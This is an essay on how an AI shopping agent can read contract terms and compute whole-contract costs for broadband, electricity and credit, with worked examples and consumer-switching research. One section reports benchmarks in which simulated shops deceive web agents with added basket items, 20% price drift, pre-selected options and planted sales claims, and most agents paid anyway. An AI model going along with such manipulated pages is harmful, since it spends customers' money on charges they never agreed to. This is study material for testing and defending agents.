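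Even when the models found a real clause, an AI judge marked their account of it wrong 51 to 57% of the time. The rate was 67 to 74% for clauses about numbers and 29 to 35% for clauses about dates. These figures probably overstate the problem because the judge failed any answer that left out an exception or a condition. Nobody had checked its verdicts against those of human experts. But missing a condition can still be expensive. If a contract lets a customer leave free only if she gives notice by 1 March, she may have to pay if she learns this on 2 March.

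Yadav and Gurugubelli think the numerical errors arise partly because models replace the figure in the contract with a more typical one. They tried to correct the errors by having several copies of a small model debate each clause, with one copy challenging the answer and another defending it with quotations. Across 120 contracts, invented clauses fell from 524 to 287, but real clauses with the wrong content fell only from 642 to 641. A second reading by the same model therefore reduces invented clauses, but a shopping agent can't rely on it to correct a misread price. Checking the price against the order page is a better test because the page is a separate source.

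Small models that run on a customer's own device may protect her privacy, but they can miss more clauses. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 models on a similar task. Commercial models wrongly answered that there was no relevant clause 1 to 7% of the time, while the worst small open model did so 31% of the time.

Newer models have since superseded the commercial models used in all these tests, and today's would probably do better. None of the contract tests used consumer contracts. They may be shorter, but the seller writes them alone and may have more reason to make a charge hard to find.

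Reading every offer in full is cheap. The three commercial models in the table cost $0.19 to $0.26 per contract, so reading 20 offers would have cost $4 to $5. In the 20-offer example, ranking by headline price cost the customer about £22 more than choosing with full information.

### Pages that mislead agents

An agent can read the terms correctly and still pay the wrong amount. Shi, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, tested five web agents on 45 shopping tasks, most of them simple, in a simulated online shop. The agents ran on GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-Plus. Newer models have since replaced all five. Each agent faced seven kinds of deception, including two that affect the bill. In one, the shop added an item, such as a donation, to the agent's basket. In the other, called price drift, the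 checkout total was 20% higher than it should have been.

The agents did every task under two sets of instructions. The first warned them only that websites might not be trustworthy. The second explicitly required them to check, before paying, that the basket contained only what the user had asked for and that the total equalled the item prices plus shipping and tax, minus discounts. If the total was wrong, they had to stop.

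| Share of runs in which the agent went ahead | General warning | Explicit rules |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested item in the basket | 100% | 11–27% |
| Total 20% too high | 100% | 75–100% |

These figures count only the runs in which an agent got as far as the deception. The rules helped a lot with unrequested items but did little about price drift. GPT-5.1 never caught the 20% increase, even with instructions to check the total. It did better when the total was 50% or 100% too high. Changing how it saw the page didn't help it catch the 20% increase, so it could probably see the numbers but didn't add them up. Newer models may be more careful, but there is no reason to leave the addition to a language model when a few lines of code can do it.

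The explicit rules also lowered GPT-5.1's completion rate on tasks involving an unrequested item, from 53% under the general warning to 9%. In some runs, the model removed the item and continued, as a customer would want. An agent ordering from Provider D should likewise untick the security software, check the new total and continue.

In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 55 real websites, including Amazon and Booking.com. They used a browser extension to add deceptive elements to the pages and wrote 313 tasks that would lead a shopper to them. Twenty-nine people avoided the deceptions 67.5% of the time, and five agents did so 62 to 68% of the time. The agents used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and a version of GPT-4o, which are also out of date. The people were mostly young and well educated, so other shoppers might do worse.

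Agents and people were both good at ignoring emotional pressure and fake claims of popularity. They were much worse at the deceptions that matter most for reading an offer. Agents avoided pre-selected options only 13 to 37% of the time, compared with 44% for people. When information was hidden, for example behind a link marked "See extra fee of the product", agents opened it 8 to 15% of the time and people 18%. An agent told to put a laptop in the basket has little reason to open that link unless it also has a box to fill in for extra charges.

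How an agent sees the page also affects which tricks it falls for. Agents that received the page's code as well as a screenshot avoided pop-up advertisements at least 93% of the time, compared with 66% for those that saw only the screenshot. But they fell for more advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons. In some cases the software had extracted the button without the small "Advertisement" label above it. Similarly, if an agent extracts £21 without the footnote about direct debit, it has the wrong price for a customer who pays by card.

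### Sales claims are not terms

The agent should fill in the fields only from the order page, the price list, the terms or a written answer from the seller. A "no hidden fees" banner is not evidence that Provider D charges no exit fee. The agent can use the listing to find out what is on offer, but it should check the listing against the other documents.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, trained models to separate genuine evidence from sales pressure. Each test gave a model the customer's constraints, genuine evidence about the options and planted material, such as a fabricated endorsement or a false claim of urgency. The correct choice was the one that the genuine evidence alone supported. In training, a model received the highest reward for a correct choice with reasons grounded in that evidence, a lower reward for a correct choice with poor reasons, and a penalty for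 a wrong choice.

| Model | Correct choices, before → after | Supported reasons, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% → 66% | 62% → 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% → 71% | 71% → 99% |
| Marin 8B | 52% → 80% | 46% → 95% |

The training clearly worked, but the trained models are small. Without this training, Claude Opus 4.8 chose correctly 88% of the time and GPT-5.5 84%, and newer models have since replaced both. A simple prompt about loyalty raised Qwen3-4B to 73%, more than the training did, but slightly lowered GPT-5.5's score. The planted material in the tests also came from the same process as the training examples, so a real seller's new trick might work better on the trained models.

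After training, the genuine evidence supported 99% of Llama's reasons, but it still made the wrong choice 29% of the time. Its reasons improved partly because it gave fewer of them. The judge also assessed each reason separately, not whether the reasons together justified the choice. Similarly, an agent could quote Provider D's £21 price, £10 delivery charge and 24-month term correctly, but fail to find out the exit fee before signing up a customer who is about to move.

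## Calculating the cost of the whole contract

The agent's record of Provider D's offer has 14 fields, but to rank D against its rivals the agent needs one number. That number is the whole-contract cost, meaning everything the customer can expect to pay over the period she will hold the deal. An ordinary program can calculate it from the extracted terms:

W = average of [A + Σ (pₜ × uₜ + fₜ)] + Σ (qⱼ × cⱼ)

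The first sum runs over the months the customer holds the contract, and the second runs over the contingent charges. The symbols are:

- W: the whole-contract cost
- A: one-off charges at the start, such as D's £10 for delivering the router
- pₜ: the price per unit in month t
- uₜ: the number of units she uses in month t
- fₜ: the fixed charges in month t, minus any credits
- cⱼ: the size of contingent charge j
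- qⱼ: the probability that she will have to pay it, or the expected number of times if it can recur

The average is over the amounts she might use. Most broadband contracts have no price per unit, so for Provider D the first part of the formula is £10 + 24 × £21 = £514. Provider C costs £528, so D looks £14 cheaper for a customer who stays for two years.

The contingent charges can reverse that order. D charges £8 for a late payment. Suppose C charges £2, and the customer's bank statements show that three of her last 24 direct debits failed. If her payments keep failing at that rate, late fees will add £24 to D's cost and £6 to C's, making C the better choice at £534 to D's £538.

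The customer's own account statements are the best source for q, followed by figures for similar customers. Asking the customer is less reliable, because people may learn of a charge only when they pay it, as some British overdraft customers did. A national average would be too high for most people and far too low for the minority who pay often.

The agent can add up the expected cost of each charge, even if the charges tend to occur together, because the average of a total equals the sum of the averages. This fails only when one event changes another price, as when a late payment ends a discount. The agent then has to calculate the total cost with and without the late payment and weight each result by its probability.

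A rare but very large loss can also look small in an expected cost. A 1% chance of a £20,000 hospital bill adds only £200 to W, so medical cover should be a hard limit rather than another term in the sum.

### Why the bill at average use is misleading

If every unit costs the same, the first sum can be simplified by working out one bill at the customer's average monthly use and multiplying by 12. This can give the wrong answer for the many tariffs whose unit price varies.

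Suppose a Texas electricity plan charges 14¢ per kilowatt-hour (kWh) and gives a $50 credit in any month when the customer uses 1,000 kWh or more. At exactly 1,000 kWh the bill is $140 − $50 = $90, so the supplier advertises the plan at 9¢ per kWh. A rival plan charges a flat 11¢ per kWh. The customer uses 900 kWh in six months of the year and 1,100 kWh in the other six, an average of 1,000.

| Monthly use | Number of months | Bill with the credit plan | Bill with the flat plan |
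|---|---|---|---|
| 900 kWh | 6 | $126 | $99 |
| 1,100 kWh | 6 | $104 | $121 |
| Whole year | 12 | $1,380 | $1,320 |

An agent that used her average would expect the credit plan to cost 12 × $90 = $1,080 and would report a saving of $240. She actually pays $60 more than with the flat plan, because she misses six credits worth $300 in total.

On the credit plan, the average price is 14¢ per kWh for a customer who uses less than 1,000 kWh in a month. At exactly 1,000 kWh, the $50 credit lowers it to 9¢. Above that, the credit is spread over more units, so the average climbs back towards 14¢. Only someone who uses exactly 1,000 kWh every month pays the advertised 9¢, and everyone else pays more per kWh. The same is true of any tariff whose average price is lowest at the usage level used for ranking.

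The credit plan can still be the right choice. For a household using 12,000 kWh a year, it costs $1,680 minus $50 for each month with a credit, so it costs less than the flat plan if the household uses at least 1,000 kWh a month in eight or more months of the year.

Next year's use is uncertain, which is a second reason to average. Suppose the agent forecasts 1,050 kWh for August, with anything from 950 to 1,150 equally likely. The customer then has a 25% chance of missing the credit, so the agent should count the credit as $37.50, not $50.

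When a tariff's price changes during the year, multiplying the average price by the average use can understate the cost, because people tend to use more electricity when it is expensive. Suppose a household uses 800 kWh a month for six months at 10¢ per kWh, then 1,200 kWh a month for six months at 20¢. Multiplying the averages gives $150 a month, but the household pays $80 a month in the first six months and $240 a month in the next six, an average of $160.

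The simplest way to avoid all three mistakes is to calculate the total bill under each tariff from at least a year of real meter readings, then repeat the calculation with somewhat higher and lower usage.

### Electricity plans built for one level of use

Electricity suppliers in Texas have designed plans around the usage level that determined their ranking on Power to Choose, a comparison website. The state's Public Utility Commission created the site in 2002, after Texas opened most of its electricity market to competition. Donna Nelson, who joined the commission in 2008 and later chaired it, told The Texas Tribune in 2016 that the site used to list prices in random order. She worried that people would see two or three high prices and give up, so she asked for the lowest to come first. She said there had been "a little bit of game playing" ever since.

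By default, the Power to Choose site ranked plans by their average price for a customer using exactly 1,000 kWh a month. Suppliers responded by offering credits that started at exactly 1,000 kWh. The top offer reached 1¢ per kWh when the state average was over 10¢, according to *Gaming the Rankings on the Texas Power to Choose Website*, a post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem. In February 2016, Malewitz reported that Nelson had asked her staff to look for violations and had wondered aloud whether the site was worth policing. She said suppliers "always find a way around that", whatever the commission did.

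Later that year the commission changed the default so that the site hid plans with usage credits or minimum-usage fees. The top offer in central Houston went from 1¢ to 6.1¢ per kWh. The new top plan had no credit, but its supplier had also designed it for 1,000 kWh. Judging by the bills Knowledge Problem calculated, each kWh cost about 4.9¢ up to 1,000 kWh and about 14.2¢ beyond that, plus a fixed charge of about $12 a month.

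Knowledge Problem then estimated what a household would pay if it used 500 kWh in some months and 2,100 in August, with an average of 1,000 a month over the year. The 6.1¢ plan would cost it 8.5¢ per kWh and the 1¢ plan 9.7¢. (The post gives a yearly total of $1,169 for the 6.1¢ plan, but the monthly bills add up to $1,018, which matches the 8.5¢ rate.) The new default therefore reduced the gap between the advertised and actual price from 8.7¢ to 2.4¢. A household that took the top offer would save roughly $150 a year under the new default, which is worthwhile but less than the change in headline prices might suggest.

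About two years later the commission stepped in again, adding a filter for plans whose price per unit depends on use. TCAP, a coalition that negotiates power contracts for Texas cities, argued for a more basic change, which was to let customers search at any level of use. Power to Choose offered only 500, 1,000 and 2,000 kWh, while state websites in New York, Pennsylvania, Massachusetts and Rhode Island accepted any figure. The change would make it harder for a supplier to design a plan that looks cheap at one listed level, but a single figure still isn't enough. A customer who entered her true average of 1,000 kWh would still see the 14¢ plan listed at 9¢ because of its credit.

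Results saved from Power to Choose (2024) show that the site still offered a filter for both kinds of plan. Suppliers still sell these plans. On the commercial site Choose Texas Power, Ritchie described a Discount Power plan in July 2026 that gives customers a $125 credit in every month they use at least 1,000 kWh. In an example from ComparePower, another commercial site, a customer who uses 1,000 kWh pays $105.00 and one who uses 999 kWh pays $204.80.

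The small print matters even for a customer who knows how much electricity she uses. According to Discount Power's *Bill Credit Bundle Plans*, the credit depends on use in each billing cycle, not each calendar month. A household that uses 33 kWh a day reaches 1,023 kWh in a 31-day cycle and gets the credit, but reaches 990 kWh in a 30-day cycle and loses it. The agent needs the billing cycle dates as well as the meter readings.

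In 2015 Knowledge Problem argued that this sort of competition was good for consumers overall, because a customer in central Houston could choose from 290 offers by more than 50 suppliers and could easily avoid the traps. One supplier sold a flat plan with "No Gimmicks" in its name for about 8¢. The argument is fair for a customer who compares her last 12 bills with each tariff, which an agent can do in seconds, but it is less convincing for a person or an agent that takes the first result.

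Nelson raised the idea of connecting Power to Choose to the state's smart-meter website, so that customers wouldn't need to know how much electricity they used. Few customers had ever logged on to the meter site. An agent with permission to read a customer's meter data could now make that connection for her.

### Teaser rates and misjudged borrowing

Electricity use is recorded and usually follows the seasons. Credit card borrowing is harder to predict because it depends partly on whether the customer keeps her resolutions. Keys and Wang (2015), in *Minimum Payments and Debt Paydown in Consumer Credit Cards*, describe the eventual cost of card debt as far from straightforward, because one card can have a promotional offer, several interest rates, and penalty and other fees.

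Suppose a customer wants to move a $2,000 debt to a new card. One card charges 5% a year for six months, and the other charges 8% for a full year. Both then charge 16%, and neither has a transfer fee. Ignoring compounding, she would pay:

| | 5% for six months | 8% for twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| She clears the debt after six months | $50 | $80 |
| She still owes it all after a year | $210 | $160 |

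The 5% card saves her $30 if she repays on time and costs her $50 more if she doesn't, so it is the better choice only if the chance that she repays after six months is above 62.5%. A customer who feels sure she will repay on time prefers it.

Shui and Ausubel (2004), in *Consumer Time Inconsistency*, studied this kind of choice with data from a large credit card experiment that assigned introductory offers at random. People preferred a lower rate for a shorter time to a higher rate for longer, even though they would have gained more from the longer offer. They were also very reluctant to switch cards, so many could not count on moving to another card when the low rate ended.

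The offers were random, so differences in who received them can't explain the result. Such differences would be harder to rule out among people who had found their own cards, because those who chose a short teaser might have been better at repaying. The experiment is over 20 years old, though, and today's cards have different rates and rules.

*Time Inconsistency in the Credit Card Market* (Shui, 2004) examines the same behaviour with two models of how people weigh the future. In the first, a borrower discounts every month of delay by the same percentage, so a plan that seems right in January still seems right in June. In the second, she always gives extra weight to the present. In January she plans to clear the debt in June, but when June arrives she would rather spend, so she puts off repaying. The preference for short teasers seems to fit the second model better.

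Lenders' behaviour also supports this, though less directly. *The Conundrum of Zero APR* (Drozd and Kowalik, 2023) documents how common promotional rates are on American credit card debt. In the basic theory of unsecured lending, a lender charges in each period for the risk of default in that period. A zero rate followed by a high one doesn't fit that pattern if borrowers stick to their plans. Drozd and Kowalik discuss one possible explanation, that borrowers don't stick to them.

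While some people borrow more than they intended, others evidently distrust themselves with credit and will turn down a free loan to stay out of debt. Cho and Rust (2013) studied a card company that offered its customers interest-free instalments more or less at random, for up to 12 months. Customers accepted only 20% of the time, and those who did often behaved as though they were deliberately restricting themselves.

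So the agent should neither assume that every customer will fail to repay nor treat "I'll clear it by June" as certain. If she still owed money when each of her last three promotions ended, the chance that she repays this balance on time is probably well under 62.5%. The agent can show her both columns of the table and explain its estimate, since she may know of something that isn't in her statements, such as a bonus due in May.

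### Households that switched and paid more

American households' electricity bills show how much people can lose in total when they choose their own suppliers. In several states, a household can buy electricity from a competing supplier or stay with its local utility at a default price, which in Massachusetts is called the basic service price. The utility delivers the power either way. Because the default price is public, state officials can compare what each household paid its supplier with what it would have paid at the default price.

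The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) made this comparison for ten years of bills. Households that had individually chosen a supplier paid $738.7 million more than they would have on basic service, including $87.4 million in the year to June 2025.

| Year to June 2025 | Low-income households | Other households | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bills above basic service | 81% | 72% | 74% |
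| Average excess on those bills | $29.03 | $27.07 | $27.53 |
| Average saving on the rest | $10.63 | $15.66 | $14.89 |
| Net loss per household | $260 | $179 | $197 |

About a quarter of bills were lower than they would have been on basic service, but the typical saving on those bills was only about half the typical excess on the bills that were higher.

According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's figures, suppliers that charged 10 to 30% more than basic service accounted for just over half of the losses, while those that charged over 90% more accounted for less than 5%. The figures don't support suppliers' claim that a few "bad actors" are to blame for the market's reputation. An agent that only screened out outrageous prices would therefore miss most of the losses.

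Pennsylvania has similar results. FirstEnergy, the state's largest electric company, reported that customers who shopped for a supplier in 2025 paid $82 million more than they would have on its default service, after subtracting what some of them saved. *Customers who shop for energy suppliers pay more* (The Express, 2026) notes that utilities make no profit on default service, so FirstEnergy loses no profit when a customer leaves that service. *PA utility commission considers new electric supplier rules* (Keith, 2026) gives a statewide figure of $350 million for 2024, from the head of the utilities' association.

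Teaser rates seem to be part of the explanation. FirstEnergy said that suppliers attract customers with a low rate and raise it after the first contract expires. Under Pennsylvania's rules, a supplier that has sent at least two notices can move a customer who does nothing into a new contract, even from a fixed price to a fluctuating one. FirstEnergy wanted such customers to return to default service. Suppliers replied that many industries renew contracts automatically, and that the last choice a customer made should stand.

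In October 2026 the state's utility commission voted 3–2 for a compromise. It let FirstEnergy restrict a programme that pays suppliers upfront for their customers' bills, based on the prices those suppliers charge, but rejected the change to renewals and ordered a statewide review. In Massachusetts, *Lawmakers appear poised to take some big swings against competitive electric suppliers* (Wolman, 2026) reported in August that legislators were close to setting new limits despite heavier lobbying by the industry. In December, Canary Media's *Time is running out for Massachusetts’ big energy affordability bill* reported that they were still negotiating the wider energy bill, with a deadline of 5 January.

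The suppliers' best reply is that these studies compare different products. Franklin Observer's *Group Cites Negatives of Eliminating Electricity Choice* sets out the case of the Retail Energy Advancement League, a suppliers' group. The Massachusetts report compares a six-month utility price with contracts lasting from three months to three years. Some suppliers also include extras that the utility doesn't sell, and others offer renewable power. A household willing to pay $200 a year for those features hasn't lost anything by paying $197. The chair of the Pennsylvania commission also said the cause of the extra cost was unclear and wanted the review to find out how many customers had chosen to pay more.

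The Massachusetts figures allow a rough test of the claim about longer contracts. A fixed price is worth most when utility prices jump, which is probably why customers of competing suppliers saved $30.4 million in one of the ten years, July 2022 to June 2023. They lost $769.1 million in the other nine. As insurance against price rises, these contracts returned about 4¢ for every dollar of extra cost. That is a poor return, though some households value certainty highly. The figures don't measure how much people valued renewable power.

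In FirstEnergy's data, customers of competing suppliers were also about nine times as likely to have their electricity cut off. Consumer advocates argue that nobody knowingly chooses a higher price she can't afford when she could lose her power. The comparison is uncertain, though, because suppliers may sign up more people who were already in financial trouble. The upfront-payment programme means they needn't check whether customers can pay. Even so, it is hard to believe that most of those people wanted a premium product.

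The Retail Energy Supply Association's *RESA Releases 2024 Energy Trend Report* gives a more favourable estimate. Customers in 14 competitive jurisdictions saved about $530.6 million from 2008 to 2024, compared with price trends in monopoly states. Because this compares states, households that switched may still have paid more than their neighbours who didn't, even if prices rose more slowly in competitive states. The saving is also small, at about $32 each for the whole period when divided among the 16.5 million households that bought from competing suppliers in 2024.

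*D.C. Third-Party Power Customers Paid 70 Percent More Than Pepco Rates* (Amanuel, 2026) reports District of Columbia data showing that households with competing suppliers paid 70% more than the local utility's rates, while commercial customers saved about $193 million. Large buyers may get better offers because they use more power, but they can also afford to have someone read the contract and watch the renewal date. An agent could do some of that work for a household.

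These results suggest two rules for an energy agent. First, it should rank the default price, meaning whatever the customer would pay by doing nothing, alongside the other offers, because for many households in these states the default would have ranked first. Second, it should include the price after a teaser rate ends, for as long as the customer is likely to stay, unless it has good reason to expect her to leave before the price rises.

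### What the APR and similar measures leave out

Regulators have tried to give borrowers an all-in figure of their own. The annual percentage rate, or APR, is the yearly rate at which a loan's repayments are worth exactly the money the borrower received:

money received = Σ [repayment ÷ (1 + APR)ᵗ]

The sum runs over all the repayments, and t is the number of years until each one. Britain and the European Union use this form. In the United States, lenders multiply the monthly rate by 12 instead, so a loan at 1% a month has an APR of 12% there and 12.7% in Britain.

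Suppose a lender advertises a one-year £1,000 loan at 10% interest and deducts a £30 arrangement fee at the start. The borrower receives £970 and repays £1,100 after a year, so the APR is 1,100 ÷ 970 − 1 = 13.4%. A 12% loan with no fee has a higher interest rate but a lower APR, and is cheaper. Because the APR includes compulsory fees, lenders can't use them to hide part of the price.

But the calculation assumes that the borrower does exactly what the contract sets out, so it leaves out late fees. It also assumes that she keeps the loan for its full term. If she repays £1,050 after six months and the lender keeps the £30, she has paid a yearly rate of 17.2%.

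A lower APR doesn't guarantee a lower total either. Borrowing $5,000 for two years at an American APR of 10% costs about $537 in interest, while four years at 8% costs about $859. The second borrower has the money for longer, which may be worth the extra $322 to her. An agent told to find the "cheapest loan" needs the borrower's preferred loan length before it compares rates.

Credit cards are harder still, because nobody knows in advance how much the customer will borrow or when she will repay. In the United States, the APR for purchases on a card is only the interest rate, and the annual fee appears separately. For someone who always owes $1,000, a card at 15% with a $95 fee costs $245 a year, compared with $180 for a card at 18% with no fee. The card with the fee becomes cheaper once the debt exceeds about $3,170, and at $5,000 it costs $845, compared with $900. Promotional rates also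 leave out fees, so a 0% offer with a 3% transfer fee costs $60 on a $2,000 debt.

The average price per kWh on a Texas electricity plan is a similar measure. It combines several charges into one figure that customers can compare, but each figure applies to only one level of electricity use. Both measures are more helpful for charges that everyone pays than for charges that depend on the customer.

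An agent can still use the official figures to check its own arithmetic. It can first apply its formula to the official assumptions, such as 1,000 kWh every month or every repayment on time, before applying it to the customer's real habits. The result should match the official figure. If the agent calculates 9¢ per kWh for a plan whose label gives 9.5¢, it has probably missed a fixed charge of $5 a month and should go back to the terms to find it.

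## Pricing lock-ins, exit fees and the chance of not leaving

The formula for whole-contract cost covers the months the customer keeps the deal, so the agent has to estimate when she will leave. The estimate matters most for a teaser rate, which is cheap only if she leaves before the rate rises.

For example, a broadband provider might charge £20 a month for 12 months and £45 a month after that, with no exit fee after the first year. A rival charges a flat £28 a month for 24 months. The customer needs broadband for two years, and the agent predicts that she could still get a £28 deal at month 12.

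| | First year | Second year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaser, then she switches on time | £240 | £336 | £576 |
| Teaser, then she stays | £240 | £540 | £780 |
| Flat price | £336 | £336 | £672 |

The teaser saves her £96 if she switches and costs her £108 more if she doesn't. In general, a teaser is worth taking only if the chance of switching on time is above

extra cost if she stays ÷ (extra cost if she stays + saving if she switches)

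Here the threshold is 108 ÷ 204, or 53%. But switching takes effort, such as comparing deals and waiting in for an engineer. If she would pay £30 to avoid that effort, the saving falls to £66 and the threshold rises to 62%.

Switching late costs less than never switching. Each month of delay costs £17, the difference between £45 and £28, so a customer who switches three months late still comes out £15 ahead, but after four months she has lost £2.

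The £28 deal at month 12 is also a forecast. Even if she is certain to switch on time, the teaser deal is cheaper only if the replacement costs less than £33.50 a month.

### When to pay an exit fee

A customer who is still inside her minimum term should leave if

monthly saving × months left > exit fee + effort of switching

What a customer has already paid makes no difference to whether she would save money by leaving. If the exit fee is a fixed amount for each remaining month, the number of months left hardly matters either, because it multiplies both the saving and the fee. Provider C charges £22 a month, and its exit fee is £20 for each month left. Switching would save money only if a rival charged less than £2 a month, so nobody will leave C for a better price.

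According to Citizens Advice's *Switch energy supplier or tariff*, a household in England can leave a fixed energy tariff free of charge in the last 49 days of the contract. Before that, the supplier may charge an exit fee.

Suppose the fee is £75, a new tariff would save £12 a month, and seven months remain. Leaving now saves £84, or £9 after the fee. If the customer waits a little over five months, she can switch without paying the fee and save about £19 over the last 49 days. Waiting therefore saves her about £10 more, provided an equally good tariff is still on sale. The agent should compare leaving today with leaving at each later date and with staying to the end.

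### What it is worth to be free to leave

A customer who can leave at any time can benefit from a fall in prices and ignore a rise. An agent that works only with average prices will miss the value of being able to leave.

Say one provider charges £27 a month for 24 months and doesn't let the customer leave early, while another guarantees £28 a month for 24 months and lets the customer leave early without a fee. In a year, the going rate for the same service is equally likely to be £22 or £34. An agent that used only the average of £28 would find no saving from switching. It would calculate the total cost of the flexible contract as £672, which is £24 more than the locked one.

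If the price fell to £22, she would switch and pay £600 over two years. If the price rose, she would stay and pay £672. The average is £636, £12 less than the locked contract would cost.

value of free exit = chance that prices fall × chance that she acts × (saving − effort)

If she always acts and switching takes no effort, free exit is worth 0.5 × £72 = £36. With £30 of effort it is worth £21, and the locked contract becomes £3 cheaper than the one with free exit. If she would also act only half the time, free exit is worth about £10.

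Ofcom (2026) reports that the average price of British broadband deals on the market fell by 6% in real terms last year. With inflation between 3 and 4%, the fall in cash terms was probably nearer 2%, or less than £1 a month on a £28 contract. On those figures alone, free exit isn't worth much. It is worth more on a street where a new full-fibre network is about to open, since new networks often undercut the established providers. Free exit also protects customers who move house or get bad service, a benefit this formula leaves out.

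### How often people switch

Follow-through means doing what a deal later requires, such as cancelling or switching on time. If people generally followed through, their chance of doing so would easily exceed the 62% needed to break even, but the evidence suggests that many don't.

When Texas opened its electricity market in January 2002, every household started with the old utility's retail company. Leaving was free and took about 15 minutes online, and the same wires delivered the power whichever company sent the bill. *Power to Choose?* (Hortaçsu, Madanizadeh and Puller, 2017) followed about 192,000 meters until April 2006. A typical household could have saved around $100 in the first year by switching, about 8% of its electricity costs. Two-thirds never left the old company, 21% switched once and 9% switched twice.

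Those who stayed may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. Hortaçsu and colleagues built a model to separate the two explanations and found that both played a part. In the early years, households valued the old company's name at about $60 a month, perhaps because they thought its power was more reliable. By the fifth year that had fallen below $15. But the average customer looked at other companies in only about 2% of months. At that rate, a customer has about a one in five chance of looking even once during the second year of our broadband deal.

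The jump from £20 to £45 might prompt her to look for another deal. Texans were more likely to search after a large summer bill, but the effect was small. When the last bill doubled, the chance of switching that month rose by about a quarter, from a base of 1%. These households had never chosen an electricity company before, so people used to shopping around for broadband should do better.

Many gym members failed to cancel contracts they had chosen themselves. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, studied 7,752 members of three clubs in New England. Members could choose a monthly contract, which renewed until they cancelled in person or by letter, or a discounted annual contract, which expired at the end of the year. Monthly members paid extra for the right to leave at any time. Yet they were 17% more likely than annual members to still be enrolled after the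 first year, even though annual members had attended more often at the start.

Members on the full monthly fee who cancelled waited an average of 2.31 full months after their last visit, paying $187 for membership they didn't use. A fifth waited at least four months. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate that someone who weighed only the fee against an hour's effort would have cancelled within about ten days. They think the most likely explanation is that members were overconfident and expected to visit more often and cancel sooner than they did. Pressure from sales staff could also explain most of the results.

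If our broadband customer were 2.31 months late, the gym average, the delay would cost her £39 of her £66 saving. But that average covers only people who eventually cancelled, so it leaves out the worst cases.

The expiry date seems to have mattered more than the right to leave. For someone who forgets to cancel, a contract that ends automatically may be better than one she can leave at any time. An agent can sometimes create an expiry date by giving notice on the day it signs up. This works well for a streaming trial but is risky for broadband, where she would be offline if the contract ended without a replacement.

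### Switching to a worse deal

Customers who do switch can still choose a poor replacement. Wilson and Waddams Price (2010), in *Do consumers switch to the best supplier?*, used two sets of data on British electricity customers who had switched only to save money. Overall, these customers obtained less than half of the savings available to them, and at least 17% moved to a deal that left them worse off. The effort of searching can't explain these losses, though it might explain why some customers settled for a decent deal instead of the best one. Wilson and Waddams Price also rule out wrong guesses about future electricity use as an explanation.

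Switching to the £28 deal saves £204 over the second year. A customer who gets only half of that saving would pay £678 over two years, against £672 for the flat price, before counting the effort of switching. So she shouldn't take the teaser even if she is certain to switch.

An earlier paper by the same economists, *Irrationality in Consumers' Switching Decisions* (Wilson and Waddams Price, 2005), suggests why people choose badly. It uses a June 2000 survey of about 3,100 households, deliberately weighted towards low incomes. Of the 394 that had switched, a third had gone to a more expensive supplier and were losing an average of £16.53 a year. As a group, the switchers had captured only a quarter of the available savings.

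Most switchers gave price as their reason and few mentioned service, so a preference for better suppliers is unlikely to explain the losses. A tenth said a sales agent had influenced them. Households also made worse choices in regions with more suppliers, which Wilson and Waddams Price attribute to information overload. Tariffs at the time combined standing charges with one or two unit rates, and a household might have had 17 tariffs to compare. An AI agent can do that arithmetic easily, so it should choose the replacement tariff as well as remind the customer to switch.

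Staying put isn't always a mistake, though. In *Switching Energy Suppliers* (2017), Deller, Giulietti and colleagues observed more than 7,000 people in a collective switching exercise. Many turned down a lower price for the same energy, and Deller and colleagues conclude that their decisions make more sense once you account for a wide enough range of non-monetary costs. The £30 in our example stands for these costs, and it should be much higher for some customers.

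As with late fees, the agent can estimate from a customer's own record how likely she is to switch on time. If two of her last four contracts ran past their end dates, that chance is probably around 50%, which is too low to make the teaser deal worthwhile.

### What leaving and staying cost in Britain in 2026

Ofcom found that 28% of broadband customers were out of contract, meaning their minimum term had ended and they hadn't agreed a new one. On average, customers in contract paid £7 to £9 a month less. The gap had narrowed significantly over the year and is smaller than the £17 in our example.

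As a rough estimate, if every contract lasted 24 months and the out-of-contract share stayed at 28%, customers would wait an average of about nine months between contracts. At £7 to £9 a month, each gap would cost £65 to £84. The average includes people who never act and others who prefer a rolling contract, so it doesn't describe a typical customer.

Only 18% of households switched internet provider last year, up from 14% in 2023. But customers can also escape the higher price without switching. According to ISPreview's *Ofcom Find 532,000 UK Consumers Taking Social Broadband and Mobile Tariffs* (2026), a summary of Ofcom's annual pricing report, 35% of households had negotiated a new deal or changed a service with an existing telecoms or TV provider. An agent should therefore ask the current provider for a price too. It may have to push, because some of the best offers aren't listed. Citizens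 Advice's *Smoke, mirrors and megabits* recommends an end to such "hidden deals".

Leaving early is much more expensive. *What it costs to leave a UK broadband contract early* (Jackson, 2026) reports data from 2,472 households that used an exit-fee calculator on the comparison site Switchity between May and August. Most had about a year left on their contracts. The median fee was £279, or £261 for broadband without television, and about 44% of households faced a fee of £300 or more.

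The last column applies the exit rule to the broadband-only figures to show how cheap a new deal would have to be for leaving to save money. It spreads the exit fee over the remaining months (13 for TalkTalk, 12 for the others) and subtracts the result from the monthly bill.

| Provider | Median monthly bill | Median exit fee | New deal must cost less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vodafone | £31 | £314 | £5 a month |
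| Virgin Media | £35 | £340 | £7 a month |
| Sky | £35 | £264 | £13 a month |
| TalkTalk | £30 | £135 | £20 a month |
| BT | £39 | £202 | £22 a month |

A new deal at £28 a month wouldn't save the typical customer of any of these providers money. This comparison is approximate, because the customer with the median bill may not be the one with the median fee. The providers' household counts add up to more than the stated total of 2,472, so the ranking may be unreliable. People who look up their exit fee are also probably not typical customers.

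Switching costs least when the contract ends, and providers have to tell customers when that is. Ofcom's *Are you in or out of contract?* (2022), updated in July 2026, explains that a provider must send a notice between 10 and 40 days before the contract ends. The notice gives the end date, the current price, the price afterwards and the provider's best deals, including those for new customers. Customers who do nothing get a reminder every year. An agent could act on the notices it can see, but they may arrive by text, email or letter.

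### Price rises during the contract

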